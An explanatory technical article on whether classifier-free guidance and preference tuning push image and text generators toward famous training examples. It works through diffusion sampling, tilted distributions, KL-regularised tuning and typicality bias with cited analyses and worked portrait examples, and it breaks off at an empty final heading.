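# Do guidance and preference tuning push generative models toward famous examples?

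## The question, the techniques and the four possible outcomes

Generative models train on very large collections of images or text, then produce new images or text in response to a typed request, called a prompt. Developers rarely release the base model, which is the model after its first large-scale training. They run image models with a setting called guidance, which makes pictures cleaner and closer to the prompt. They also train image and text models further to produce outputs that people prefer, which is called preference tuning.

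Guidance and preference tuning are both suspected of pulling a model's answers to generic prompts toward the best-known examples in its training data. A generic prompt, such as "a city", "a portrait" or "a story", names a kind of thing but no particular work, person or character. If the suspicion is right, "a portrait" would produce images that resemble the Mona Lisa, perhaps even near-copies of it, more often than it would without these adjustments. The suspicion combines several claims that need separate evidence.

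### How the models generate

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers mix random noise into a picture and have a neural network predict the noise they added. To generate a picture, the model starts from an array of pure noise, as Shirvani (2026) explains in *Image Generation Models*. At each step, the network uses the current array, the step number and the prompt to predict the noise. The sampler removes part of that noise, usually adds back a little fresh noise, and passes the result to the next step. Early models took about a thousand steps, while later samplers skip most of them and run ten to fifty times faster. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as coarse-to-fine, with rough structure appearing first and detail later. An image model's variety comes from the noise, since two runs with the same prompt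 differ because they start from different noise.

Language models build text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares choosing the next token to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into one piece per token, each as long as its token's probability. The token that the dart hits is added to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next throw. The most likely token has the longest piece, but the dart often misses it. If the most likely token has probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, the dart hits it all ten times about once in 2,900 tries. Some image generators work this way too, with pieces of a picture in place of words.

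Users and developers can adjust the token probabilities before the model samples from them. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With three tokens at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 squares them and gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after rescaling. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of tokens that together hold, say, 95% of the probability. Either setting can narrow the output without any tuning, so a fair comparison of a model before and after tuning has to hold both fixed.

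### Guidance

Classifier-free guidance, or just guidance, changes the denoising loop. At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler combines them:

prediction = g × (prediction with the prompt) + (1 − g) × (prediction without the prompt)

The number g is the guidance scale. At g = 1 the second term vanishes and the sampler uses the prompted prediction, so 1 means no guidance. Above 1, guidance exaggerates any change the prompt makes to the prediction. Suppose that for one pixel the network predicts 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it. At g = 3 the sampler uses 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.9, which is higher than both predictions.

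*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Google's Imagen model, uses this form of the formula. Other papers use 0 rather than 1 to mean no guidance. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022), which introduced the method, uses a strength w equal to g − 1, so its w = 3 is a guidance scale of 4. One network can make both predictions because developers blank out the prompt at random during training, for instance in 10% of cases.

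Ho and Salimans wanted guidance to reduce variety, or at least accepted that it would in return for better images. Older kinds of image generator had a control, much like temperature, that improved individual images but made them more alike. Diffusion models had no equivalent until classifier guidance, which needed a second network to classify images. Ho and Salimans set out to get the same effect without that network. The open question is where the remaining outputs cluster.

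### Four kinds of tuning

Guidance leaves the network alone and changes only the sampling. Tuning changes the network itself.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A language model still predicts the next token, but the text now consists of questions with good answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the effect of tuning with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then continues with scraps of web text about online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through SFT and the later stages, answers in two sentences. The scraps count as variety but are useless as an answer, so some of the variety that tuning removes has no value. The effect of SFT also depends a good deal on who wrote the examples.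 Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, study one model that learned from roughly 2.3 million examples, all written by just two other models.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments of outputs instead of example answers. People compare outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any output. The generator then produces many outputs, and training makes the ones with high scores more probable. Lambert points out that this signal applies to a whole response, whereas SFT works token by token, and that it also covers what to avoid. The reward model only approximates what people like, and optimizing too hard for its score makes the results worse, so developers usually constrain the tuned model to stay near its starting point.

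Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same sort of data as RLHF, pairs of a preferred and a rejected output, but has no separate reward model. Training adjusts the generator directly so that preferred outputs become more probable relative to rejected ones. Lambert describes it as a simpler way to solve the same problem as RLHF. In its usual form, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas RLHF scores new outputs as the generator changes. Both are forms of preference tuning, and researchers apply both to image and text models.

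Aesthetic tuning is specific to images. People rate pictures for beauty, and a network learns to predict their ratings. Developers can then use the predicted rating as a filter, training only on pictures that score well, or as a reward, much as in RLHF. Filtering complicates research because it changes the training data. If celebrated paintings score well, they make up a larger share of the filtered data, and a model can generate more of them simply by matching that data.

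### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Less variety means that the outputs for one prompt have become more alike, but not necessarily more typical. For example, *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (Liu, Janowicz and Karimi, 2026) mentions that popular models return 27 disproportionately often when a user asks for a number between 1 and 50. The answers collapse onto one number, even though 27 is hardly more typical than 26 or 31.

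A prototype is the most typical member of a category. In cognitive psychology, prototype theory holds that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others (a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is). A prototype need not match any single training item. Liu and colleagues note that image models asked for a person frequently draw a man. If all of those men had regular features and a neutral expression, the model would have converged on a type without depicting anyone in particular.

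A famous exemplar is a particular well-known work, place or character, such as Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* or Nintendo's Mario. A model can generate a recognisable exemplar without copying an existing picture. For example, given the prompt "a video game character", it might produce Mario riding a bicycle through a library, in a pose that no training image contains.

A model regurgitates a training item when it outputs a near-copy of it. This requires memorization, meaning that the model stores enough about the item to reproduce it. However, a model can memorize an item and almost never output it.

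Regurgitation can also occur without the other outcomes. A model that returned a different training photograph every time would copy constantly but still produce varied images. A product photo that appears thousands of times in the training data may be reproduced almost pixel for pixel, even though it isn't famous. Variety is the easiest of the four outcomes to measure, but evidence about variety alone can't show whether famous works appear more often or whether copying increases.

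### Why "push" needs a baseline

Guidance or tuning pushes a model toward famous examples only if it causes the model to produce them more often. Suppose that 70 of every 100 training pictures captioned "Vienna" show St. Stephen's Cathedral. A model that faithfully reproduces those proportions will show the cathedral in 70% of its pictures of Vienna without any push. Aboulalaâ makes the same point about words. If a continuation is correct in 45% of contexts, a model should write it 45% of the time, and a model that always writes it over-represents it. So when Liu and colleagues find that the cathedral dominates OpenAI models' pictures of the city, the cause could be guidance, tuning or how often people photograph the cathedral.

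The test is whether an output is amplified, meaning that its share rises above its share of the training data or above its share without guidance or tuning. If the cathedral makes up 70% of the training pictures and 91% of the outputs, its share has grown by a factor of 1.3. The two baselines can give different results. If the cathedral makes up 50% of the training pictures and 70% of the outputs both with and without guidance, then something in ordinary training amplified it and guidance added nothing.

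Comparing a model's output with that of the unadjusted model is more informative about guidance and tuning than comparing it with the training data. It is also easier, because it requires only the same model with one thing changed, whereas many developers keep their training data private. Outsiders who study a commercial product often have neither baseline, so they can show that a famous work appears frequently but not why.

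### Measures

The simplest way to count variety is the Hill number, a measure from ecology that turns a list of shares into an effective number of kinds. Its common "order 2" form is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Liu and colleagues compare two forests of 1,000 trees. One has ten species with 100 trees each, so its Hill number is 10. The other has 900 trees of one species and 100 of a second, so its Hill number is 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2, barely more than that of a forest with a single species.

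Calculating the Hill number requires sorting the outputs into kinds first. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, requires only a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of outputs. The similarities form a square table. The table's eigenvalues are divided by the number of outputs, and the score is the exponential of the entropy of the results. For two outputs with similarity s, the divided eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If a blue diamond and a blue square, which share a colour but not a shape, are given a similarity of 0.5, these values are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is about 1.75. The score would be 1 if the two outputs were identical and 2 if they were wholly different.

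Embedding distance is a cruder but very common measure. A network converts each output into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that outputs with similar content get similar lists. Karouzos and colleagues take the cosine distance between the embeddings of each pair of answers and average over the pairs. An average of 0 means total collapse. For the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the cosine similarity is 0.6 and the distance is 0.4. Friedman and Dieng object that average distance becomes less sensitive as variety grows. In a large sample divided equally among wholly different kinds, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when the number of kinds goes from two to four, but only to 0.875 when it goes from four to eight, while the Vendi score doubles both times.

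To measure copying, researchers compare a model's outputs with its training data. For images, they use a network that recognises the same picture after cropping or recolouring. An output's copy-detection score is its similarity to the closest training image, and outputs that score above a chosen threshold count as copies. If 12 of 1,000 outputs exceed the threshold, the copying rate is 1.2%. A stricter threshold lowers the rate even when the model is the same, so rates from studies with different thresholds can't be compared directly.

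For text, the usual measure is verbatim match length, the longest run of consecutive words or tokens that an output shares with a training document. This measure can miss lightly edited copies. For example, "the old harbour lay silent under the first snow" and "the old harbour lay quiet under the first snow" differ in only one of nine words, but their longest shared run is four words. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) deals with such near-exact copies.

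### A portrait example

This invented example shows the effects in numbers. An image model without guidance or preference tuning receives the prompt "portrait painting", and its outputs fall into three groups. The middle column gives each group's share of the outputs for this prompt, and the right-hand column gives its share across all prompts.

| Output | For "portrait painting" | Over all prompts |
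|---|---|---|
| One famous picture | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary portraits | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| Loosely related images | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The right-hand column adds up to 0.32 because the remaining 0.68 goes to images that have nothing to do with portraits.

Ordinary portraits have the highest total probability, 0.6, but it is spread over a huge number of different pictures, each far less likely than the famous picture at 0.2. The famous picture is therefore the most likely single output, though four requests in five return something else. A technique that favours the most likely picture would favour the famous one, while one that favours the most likely group would favour ordinary portraits. Guidance acts on the ratios by which the prompt multiplies each share, which are 10 for the famous picture, 6 for ordinary portraits and 1 for loosely related images.

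The example also shows that a variety score is a poor measure of how often famous examples appear. If each of the three groups counts as one kind, the Hill number is 1 / (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.04), or about 2.3. If an adjustment swaps the first two shares, giving the famous picture 0.6 and ordinary portraits 0.2, the famous picture's share triples but the Hill number stays the same. If the shares instead become 0.1, 0.85 and 0.05, variety clearly falls, with the Hill number dropping to about 1.4, even though the famous picture appears half as often.

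## Mathematical analyses of guidance

The guidance formula specifies each denoising step, but not which pictures come out at the end or how often. Several groups of researchers have tried to work that out using distributions simple enough to analyse exactly, usually a few bell-shaped clusters on a line. Their analyses show what sort of output guidance favours and which assumptions that depends on, but they can't settle whether it favours famous works, because the distributions contain no paintings or captions.

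### The intended target

Let p(x|c) be the probability that the model generates picture x for prompt c without guidance, and p(x) the probability that it generates x with no prompt. The network's noise prediction doubles as a direction. Reversed and rescaled, it points the way in which the log-probability of the current noisy picture rises fastest, a direction that mathematicians call the score. Guidance adds g times the prompted score to (1 − g) times the unprompted one. Multiplying a logarithm by g is the same as raising the probability inside it to the power g, so the combination is the score of

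p(x|c)^g × p(x)^(1−g)

Rescaled to add up to 1, this is the tilted target, and many researchers have taken it for the distribution that guidance samples. Splitting off one factor of p(x|c) makes it easier to read:

p(x|c) × (p(x|c) / p(x))^(g−1)

The first factor is the picture's probability under the unguided model. The second is a ratio raised to a power that grows with the guidance scale g. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals p(c|x) / p(c), where p(c|x) is the probability that picture x has prompt c, so it measures how strongly the picture points to the prompt. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, describe this as sharpening a classifier to emphasize the "best" exemplars of the prompt. "Best" here means easiest to identify, and a common picture isn't necessarily easy to identify. The second factor therefore favors pictures that are distinctive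 of the prompt, while frequency matters only through the first factor, which doesn't grow with g.

In the portrait example from the previous section, the ratios were 10 for the famous picture, 6 for ordinary portraits and 1 for loosely related images. At g = 3, the tilted target multiplies each share by the square of its ratio.

| Output | Share at g = 1 | Ratio squared | Product | Share at g = 3 |
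|---|---|---|---|---|
| One famous picture | 20% | 100 | 20.0 | 47.8% |
| Ordinary portraits | 60% | 36 | 21.6 | 51.7% |
| Loosely related images | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5% |

The famous picture's share more than doubles, and it reaches 72% at g = 5. Most of the early gain comes from the loosely related images, which almost vanish, while ordinary portraits lose much less.

The result depends on the famous picture's share over all prompts, even if its share under this prompt stays the same. That overall share was 0.02. Suppose the picture also turns up under "woman", "museum" and "Renaissance", so that its overall share is 0.10. Its ratio drops from 10 to 2, and guidance at g = 3 reduces its share of the portraits from 20% to 3.5%. The tilted target amplifies the picture if its overall share is below about 0.038 and suppresses it if the share is higher.

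Real fame could make the tilt either raise or lower an image's probability. People presumably caption the Mona Lisa with its title far more often than with the words "portrait painting". If a model distinguishes between those captions, the picture would be weak evidence for the generic prompt, and the tilt would make the picture less likely to be generated. If the model treats the title as another way of asking for a portrait, the tilt would make the picture more likely.

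### Why real guidance misses the target

To sample from the tilted target, a diffusion model would need the scores of that target after noise is added to it. Guidance instead starts with the prompted and unprompted distributions after noise is added to each, then tilts the first against the second. Changing the order changes the result, so guidance doesn't sample from the tilted target.

Bradley and Nakkiran show the size of the gap in an example where they can solve everything. Prompted outputs form a bell curve with variance 1, and unprompted outputs form one with variance 2, both centred at 0. They compare two standard samplers. DDPM adds fresh noise at each step and DDIM doesn't, so a DDIM output depends only on the starting noise. Without guidance the two produce the same distribution. Their formulas give these variances:

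| | g = 1 | g = 3 | g = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted target | 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DDPM with guidance | 1 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| DDIM with guidance | 1 | 0.25 | 0.008 |

Both samplers produce distributions narrower than the target, and the variance of DDIM's distribution halves each time g increases by one. In practice, however, the two samplers generate images that look much alike, and Bradley and Nakkiran leave open why the theory predicts such a large difference.

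They also show that, in the limit of very small steps, each step of guided DDPM is equivalent to two moves. The first is an ordinary denoising step for the prompt, without guidance. The second nudges the picture toward the tilted distribution at the current noise level, but with a power of 2g − 1 in place of g. At g = 3, for example, the nudge is toward a distribution tilted as if g were 5. Because one nudge per step is too little, the sampler never fully reaches the tilted distribution at any noise level.

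For DDIM, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive an exact expression for the output:

output(x) ∝ tilted target(x) × exp(−½ g (g − 1) D(x))

Here D(x) adds up the squared difference between the prompted and unprompted scores along the path that ends at x. The extra factor penalizes pictures whose paths run through regions where the two scores differ strongly. In the bell-curve example, the difference grows with distance from 0, so the penalty trims the tails. This is why DDIM's variance is 0.25 instead of the target's 0.50. In the standard noise schedule, the early, noisy steps contribute far more to D(x) than the late ones. The early steps settle a picture's rough structure, so the penalty probably affects composition more than fine detail.

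Bradley and Nakkiran's other example is closer to the question of famous works. Prompted outputs fall into twelve narrow, evenly spaced clusters, one with about 48% of the probability and the other eleven with about 5% each. Unprompted outputs spread almost evenly over the whole range. Because p(x) is nearly flat, the ratio p(x|c) / p(x) is large wherever p(x|c) is large, so in this example guidance favors the most frequent prompted outputs. At g = 3, the largest cluster's ratio to each of the others grows from about ten to one to roughly a thousand to one, and it holds more than 98% of the tilted target's probability. In their simulations, the guided samples also gathered around that cluster.

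They built this example to show that guidance can also prevent bad samples. They trained a small network on the clusters, and its predictions were most accurate near the dominant one, where it had seen the most data. Without guidance, it put too many samples in the low-probability gaps between clusters. With guidance, its samples stayed where its predictions were good. So some of the variety that guidance removes comes from the network's mistakes.

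### Toward the edge

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) isolates the sampler's contribution by considering two equally common classes that don't overlap. Every member of the first class can be classified with certainty, so the ratio is 2 for all of them. Tilting multiplies all their probabilities by the same number, which normalization cancels, so the tilted target is the same at every guidance scale. If guidance sampled this target, raising g would have no effect.

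Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, as the guidance strength g rises, samples concentrate at the edge of the requested class farthest from the other class. They trace this to an extra push in the sampler's equation. Its size is (g − 1), times the probability that the current noisy point belongs to the other class, times the distance between the two classes' expected outputs. Early on, heavy noise makes the classes hard to tell apart, so this probability is still substantial and the push is strong. It drives points away from the other class and past the far side of the requested one. As the noise fades, the points come back, but they reach the far edge too late to spread out across the class.

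The proof alone covers only guidance scales (g) far larger than those used in practice. The lower end of the guaranteed interval is α × (1 − 32/√ln(g − 1)), where α is the position of the far edge, and it stays below zero until g has more than 400 digits. The evidence for ordinary scales comes from a simulation in which Chidambaram and colleagues drew 500 samples from one of two separated squares at several values of g. The samples crowded toward the far side as g rose, and g = 4 best combined tight crowding with keeping samples inside the square.

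At higher guidance scales, some samples fell outside the data altogether. Another of their theorems explains how this can happen. In the case they construct, any error in the network's predictions, however small, sends nearly every sample outside the data once g is large enough. This happens because the overshoot carries the point into regions where the network had almost no training data. The resulting outputs are distortions rather than copies, since they match no possible training item.

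Chidambaram and colleagues call the points at the edge "archetypes". These are the members of the class least like anything outside it, although the word suggests typical examples. For portraits, an archetype might resemble a caricature, with every feature that separates portraits from landscapes exaggerated.

### Entropy, and a class with neighbours on both sides

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, study the loss of variety directly. They measure variety by entropy, which is higher when outputs are more spread out. In their model, each class is a single bell-shaped cluster, and all clusters have the same shape and width. For DDIM, they prove that the entropy of the guided outputs never exceeds that of the unguided ones. They have no such result for DDPM. The theorem compares guidance only with no guidance, so it doesn't rule out higher entropy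 at g = 5 than at g = 3.

They also prove that if the clusters lie in roughly unrelated directions from some common point, guidance raises the probability that a classifier would assign an output to the requested class, and that this probability approaches 1 as g grows. This is consistent with interpreting the ratio as distinctiveness. Neither result shows guidance favoring a particular work, since a class with one smooth cluster has no famous member.

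An example at the end of their paper shows that guidance does not always lead to an edge. Three clusters sit in a row, and the prompt specifies the middle one. Because there is a wrong class on each side, the two pushes oppose each other. At moderate guidance, the middle cluster condenses around its own centre. With strong guidance and large steps, it splits in two and each half moves toward one of the neighbours, because the sampler overcorrects at every step. With smaller steps, the split occurs only at a higher guidance scale, and with infinitely small steps it never happens.

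Guidance can therefore lead to a class's edge or to its middle, depending partly on what surrounds the class. "Portrait" presumably has neighbours in many directions, such as photographs, sculptures, landscapes and drawings of animals. Guidance could lead to its edge along one of these directions and to its middle along another.

### Toward the sample that starts from zero noise

Every model so far, except the one with twelve clusters, treated the prompted distribution as a single block. But a prompt like "portrait painting" covers many kinds of picture, and the question about famous works is which kind guidance favors. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the first exact solution for a prompted distribution with several clusters.

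Pfrommer and colleagues assume that the prompted outputs form several bell-shaped clusters of the same shape and width. The clusters may have different shares of the probability, but their centres are all the same distance from a common midpoint. The unprompted outputs are assumed to form a single cluster of the same width, centred on that midpoint. This reverses the usual picture, in which the unprompted distribution contains everything and the prompt selects a part of it. Pfrommer and colleagues justify the reversal by pointing out that real models produce much worse images without a prompt. They treat the unprompted prediction as a blurry summary in which the clusters can't be distinguished.

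In a one-dimensional example from Pfrommer and colleagues, two equal clusters of width 1 sit at −3 and 3, and an unprompted cluster sits at 0. The unprompted prediction contributes only a drift toward the midpoint. Subtracting it leaves each cluster's offset from the midpoint, which guidance multiplies by g. At g = 3, the sampler follows exactly the motion that would produce clusters at −9 and 9 with three times the variance. Guidance thus exaggerates whatever separates a cluster from the average, an effect Pfrommer and colleagues call the magnification of features.

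The sampler doesn't quite produce the magnified clusters, because it starts in the wrong place for them. Producing them would take starting noise with variance 3, and the real sampler starts with variance 1. Compared with what the magnified clusters require, too many runs start near zero and too few start far from it. The output therefore equals the magnified mixture times a correction:

correction(x) = g^(n/2) × exp(−((g − 1)/(2g)) × s(x)²)

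Here n is the number of dimensions, and s(x) is the distance from zero, in cluster widths, of the starting noise that leads to output x. The correction is largest when s(x) = 0, at the picture the sampler would generate from an array of zeros instead of random noise. The sampler produces too many outputs near this zero-noise sample and too few far from it. Pfrommer and colleagues call this mode collapse, and they look for both effects in real image models.

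The formula gives these figures for the right-hand cluster:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Magnified cluster, g = 3 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| Actual guided output, g = 3 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 9.7 |

The correction pulls the cluster inward and cuts off its outer tail, but the guided cluster is still wider than the unguided one, with 3.4 units between its outer percentiles compared with 2.6. The theorem describes concentration relative to the magnified mixture, and in this example there is no collapse relative to the model before guidance.

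Pfrommer and colleagues also prove a limit on the concentration. The factor (g − 1)/(2g) never exceeds one half, however large g becomes, and the correction is never narrower than an original cluster. Their proof implies that two outputs of the guided sampler are never closer together than the noise samples they started from, so guidance in this model can't reduce all outputs to a single picture.

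However, smaller clusters can still disappear under this limit, because the theorem allows unequal shares. In one dimension, if the right-hand cluster has 60% of the probability without guidance, it has 67% at g = 3 and 78% at g = 9, and its share approaches 100% as g grows. That cluster keeps its width, so a model could satisfy the limit and still return only one kind of portrait.

### Whether the edge and the centre conflict

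Chidambaram and colleagues find that outputs move to the edge of the class, while Pfrommer and colleagues find that they gather around a central sample. Much of the apparent conflict comes from two meanings of "centre". The central sample is the one generated from zero noise, the centre of the space of starting noise, and it need not be in the middle of the class.

A second example from Chidambaram and colleagues shows both effects. The requested class is a bell curve of width 1 centred at 1, and the other class is its mirror image at −1. Without guidance, their equation takes starting noises of −1, 0 and 1 to outputs of 0, 1 and 2. Solved numerically at g = 4, it takes them to about 1.75, 2.3 and 2.95. Guidance has moved all three outputs away from the other class and closer together, reducing the distance between the outer two from 2 to 1.2. Pfrommer and colleagues' table has a similar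 pattern, in which the cluster moves from 3 to 8 and its outer tail gets shorter.

The two accounts disagree about width because they make different assumptions about the unprompted distribution. Guidance narrows the requested class in the examples by Chidambaram, Wu, and Bradley and Nakkiran, where the unprompted distribution is broader than the prompted one and contains other classes to move away from. Guidance widens each cluster in the one-dimensional case by Pfrommer and colleagues, where the unprompted distribution is only as wide as a single cluster. They call this assumption unrealistic because real unprompted outputs should vary much more. A broader unprompted distribution would probably restore some of the narrowing, but no one has solved that case exactly for several clusters.

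Whether guidance favors frequent or distinctive outputs also depends on the assumption about the unprompted model. In the portrait table, the unprompted model produces the famous picture 2% of the time, so guidance can discount works that are common even without the prompt. In Pfrommer and colleagues' model, and in the example with twelve clusters, the unprompted model doesn't distinguish between clusters, so guidance can't discount any of them, and the most common kind of output under the prompt becomes more common. Real models lie in between. Pfrommer and colleagues say it is unclear whether their account will still apply once unprompted generation improves. If better unprompted models can distinguish between the clusters, guidance should depend more on distinctiveness.

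### Where a famous work would fit

Even with a blurry unprompted model, the most common kind of output need not be a famous work. Suppose that near-copies of one celebrated portrait form the largest cluster, with 40% of the outputs, and that three kinds of ordinary portrait have 20% each. If the three ordinary kinds resemble each other, they lie close together on the other side of the midpoint and act almost like one cluster of 60%. By the calculation above, at g = 3 their combined share rises to about 67% and the celebrated portrait's share falls to about 33%. Starting from zero noise, the sampler first moves toward the average of all the clusters, weighted by their shares, so several similar kinds of picture can outweigh a single famous one, and the outputs would then converge on a prototype.

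If the ordinary portraits instead scatter in all directions, their pulls largely cancel out, and the famous one can dominate with a much smaller share. The theorem allows both arrangements, and which one holds for "portrait", "city" or "story" depends on the training data.

None of these theorems shows that the zero-noise sample is a training image or resembles a famous one. Pfrommer and colleagues define this sample by the sampler's motion, so it need not match anything in the data. In their example with two equal clusters, it is exactly 0, midway between them, where the model generates almost nothing. The far edge in Chidambaram and colleagues' theorem need not be a famous image either, because its location depends on where the other classes are, not on which works people reproduce most.

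The clusters also represent a memorized picture poorly. Near-copies of one image would form a spike far narrower than the spread of ordinary portraits, but Pfrommer and colleagues' theorem requires every cluster to have the same width. It therefore does not cover how guidance acts on such a spike, which researchers have mostly studied through experiments.

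## Mathematical analyses of preference tuning

Guidance does not sample from the distribution that its formula suggests. Preference tuning is easier to analyse because its objective has an exact solution, which a perfectly trained model would reach. Researchers agree on this solution but disagree about why it tends to cover a narrow range of outputs. Whether it favors famous works depends largely on what counts as a single output.

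### The objective and its solution

RLHF looks for the model π with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting model, usually one that has already been through SFT. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the tuned model has moved from it. It is the average, over the tuned model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, and it is zero if the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

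Without the penalty the objective has a bad solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximizing reward alone turns a language model into a degenerate distribution, with all its probability on the highest-scoring output. With the penalty, the best model is

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the reward for output x. Every output keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. In the Bayesian reading, the starting model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence that updates it. DPO has the same solution.

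Suppose one output starts out twice as likely as another and scores 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 2.7, so the odds rise from 2:1 to about 5:1. At β = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000, and the model almost never produces the second output.

A famous work can have an advantage in either part of the formula, the starting probability or the reward. If it appears often in the training data, it may have a high starting probability, and that advantage carries over. Tuning raises the work's share relative to other good outputs only if the reward also favors it.

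### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the reward does favor likely outputs, because the people who rate them do. They draw on psychological findings that people like what they have met before, and that they judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process. They call the resulting preference typicality bias and model the reward as

r(x) = usefulness(x) + α × log π_ref(x)

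where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the solution contributes a factor of exp(α log π_ref(x)/β), which is π_ref(x) raised to the power α/β. The tuned model is therefore

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness(x)/β)

Among equally useful outputs, tuning raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them to sum to 1. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the power is 3. Tuning then resembles sampling at a temperature of one third, except that it acts on whole outputs instead of single tokens. Typicality breaks ties between equally useful outputs, so it should matter most for requests with many good answers, such as jokes and stories.

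Zhang and colleagues estimated α using HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and tested whether the response with the higher likelihood under a base model was also rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B's likelihoods and 0.65 using GLM 4.5's, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the likelihood difference was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. A fit to all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for correctness, gave estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

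In a further check on four preference datasets, five smaller base models assigned the higher probability to the preferred response in about 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. In one of these datasets, the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people.

This is good evidence that people rating text tend to prefer the more likely response, but weaker evidence about why. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more helpful and more predictable.

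The size of the effect is harder to estimate because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response, which is L times the average for a response of L tokens. If raters respond to the average, the power is 1 + α/(βL). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, this gives 2.1 for a five-token answer and 1.03 for a 200-token story. The original formula gives 6.7 for both with the same values.

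Even the milder version could matter for memorized text. A memorized passage might have a negative log-probability near zero per token, compared with roughly 1.9 (in natural-log units) for an ordinary short story. At the same α and β, the bias alone would multiply the passage's odds relative to that story by about 50,000. But this estimate extrapolates the fitted line far beyond ordinary pairs of responses, and a rater who recognises a famous passage may rate it lower for being unoriginal.

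Developers now often get preferences from AI judges, which might have their own bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through tuning, both as writers of short stories and as judges of them. The tuned models wrote more predictable stories, but no tuned judge's estimated preference for the more predictable of two stories grew by even one percentage point. The study could, however, have missed an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. Only one of the seven judges, an untuned one, clearly preferred predictable stories. So the α measured from human ratings may not apply to AI judges, at least small ones.

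### The portrait example at power 3

Suppose raters find all the images in the portrait example equally useful and typicality bias gives a power of 3. The result depends on how many different images each group contains.

| Output | Starting share | Power 3, each group a single image | Power 3, other groups split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One famous picture | 20% | 3.4% | 99.99% |
| Ordinary portraits | 60% | 93.1% | 0.0075% |
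| Loosely related images | 20% | 3.4% | 0.0025% |

In the third column, cubing the three shares gives 0.008, 0.216 and 0.008, so ordinary portraits are still by far the most likely. In the last column, the 0.6 is split among 600 different portraits and the 0.2 among 200 different loosely related images, so each of these images has a probability of 0.001. The cube of that is one billionth, and the cubes for all 800 images add up to 0.0000008, compared with 0.008 for the famous picture.

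The result reverses with far fewer than 600 portraits. A group of five equally likely ordinary portraits still beats the famous picture, but a group of six loses to it.

With guidance, by contrast, splitting the ordinary portraits does not change the famous picture's probability, which is 48% under the tilted target at a guidance scale of 3. The split divides the portraits' probability by 600 both with the prompt and without it, so the ratio that guidance acts on stays at 6.

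Raising a distribution to a power therefore favors a famous example only where probability is concentrated on one item. This condition fits works that appear many times in the training data in nearly the same form, such as the Mona Lisa or the opening lines of a well-known novel. It fits the Eiffel Tower less well, because people have photographed the tower from every side and in all weather. A model's probability for it is therefore spread over a vast number of different pictures, none of which is especially likely.

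The result also depends on whether raters prefer a familiar output or a familiar kind of output. The formula assumes that they respond to the probability of the exact output, which favors the repeated picture. If they respond to how typical its kind is, the power applies to the probabilities of the groups, which favors ordinary portraits. The psychological findings that Zhang and colleagues cite support both possibilities. People come to like a particular thing through repeated exposure to it, but they also accept things more readily when they match a general mental model, which seems closer to a preference for prototypes. The HelpSteer estimate can't distinguish between the two, since a response can be likely even if the rater has never seen it before.

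### What the prompting remedy restored

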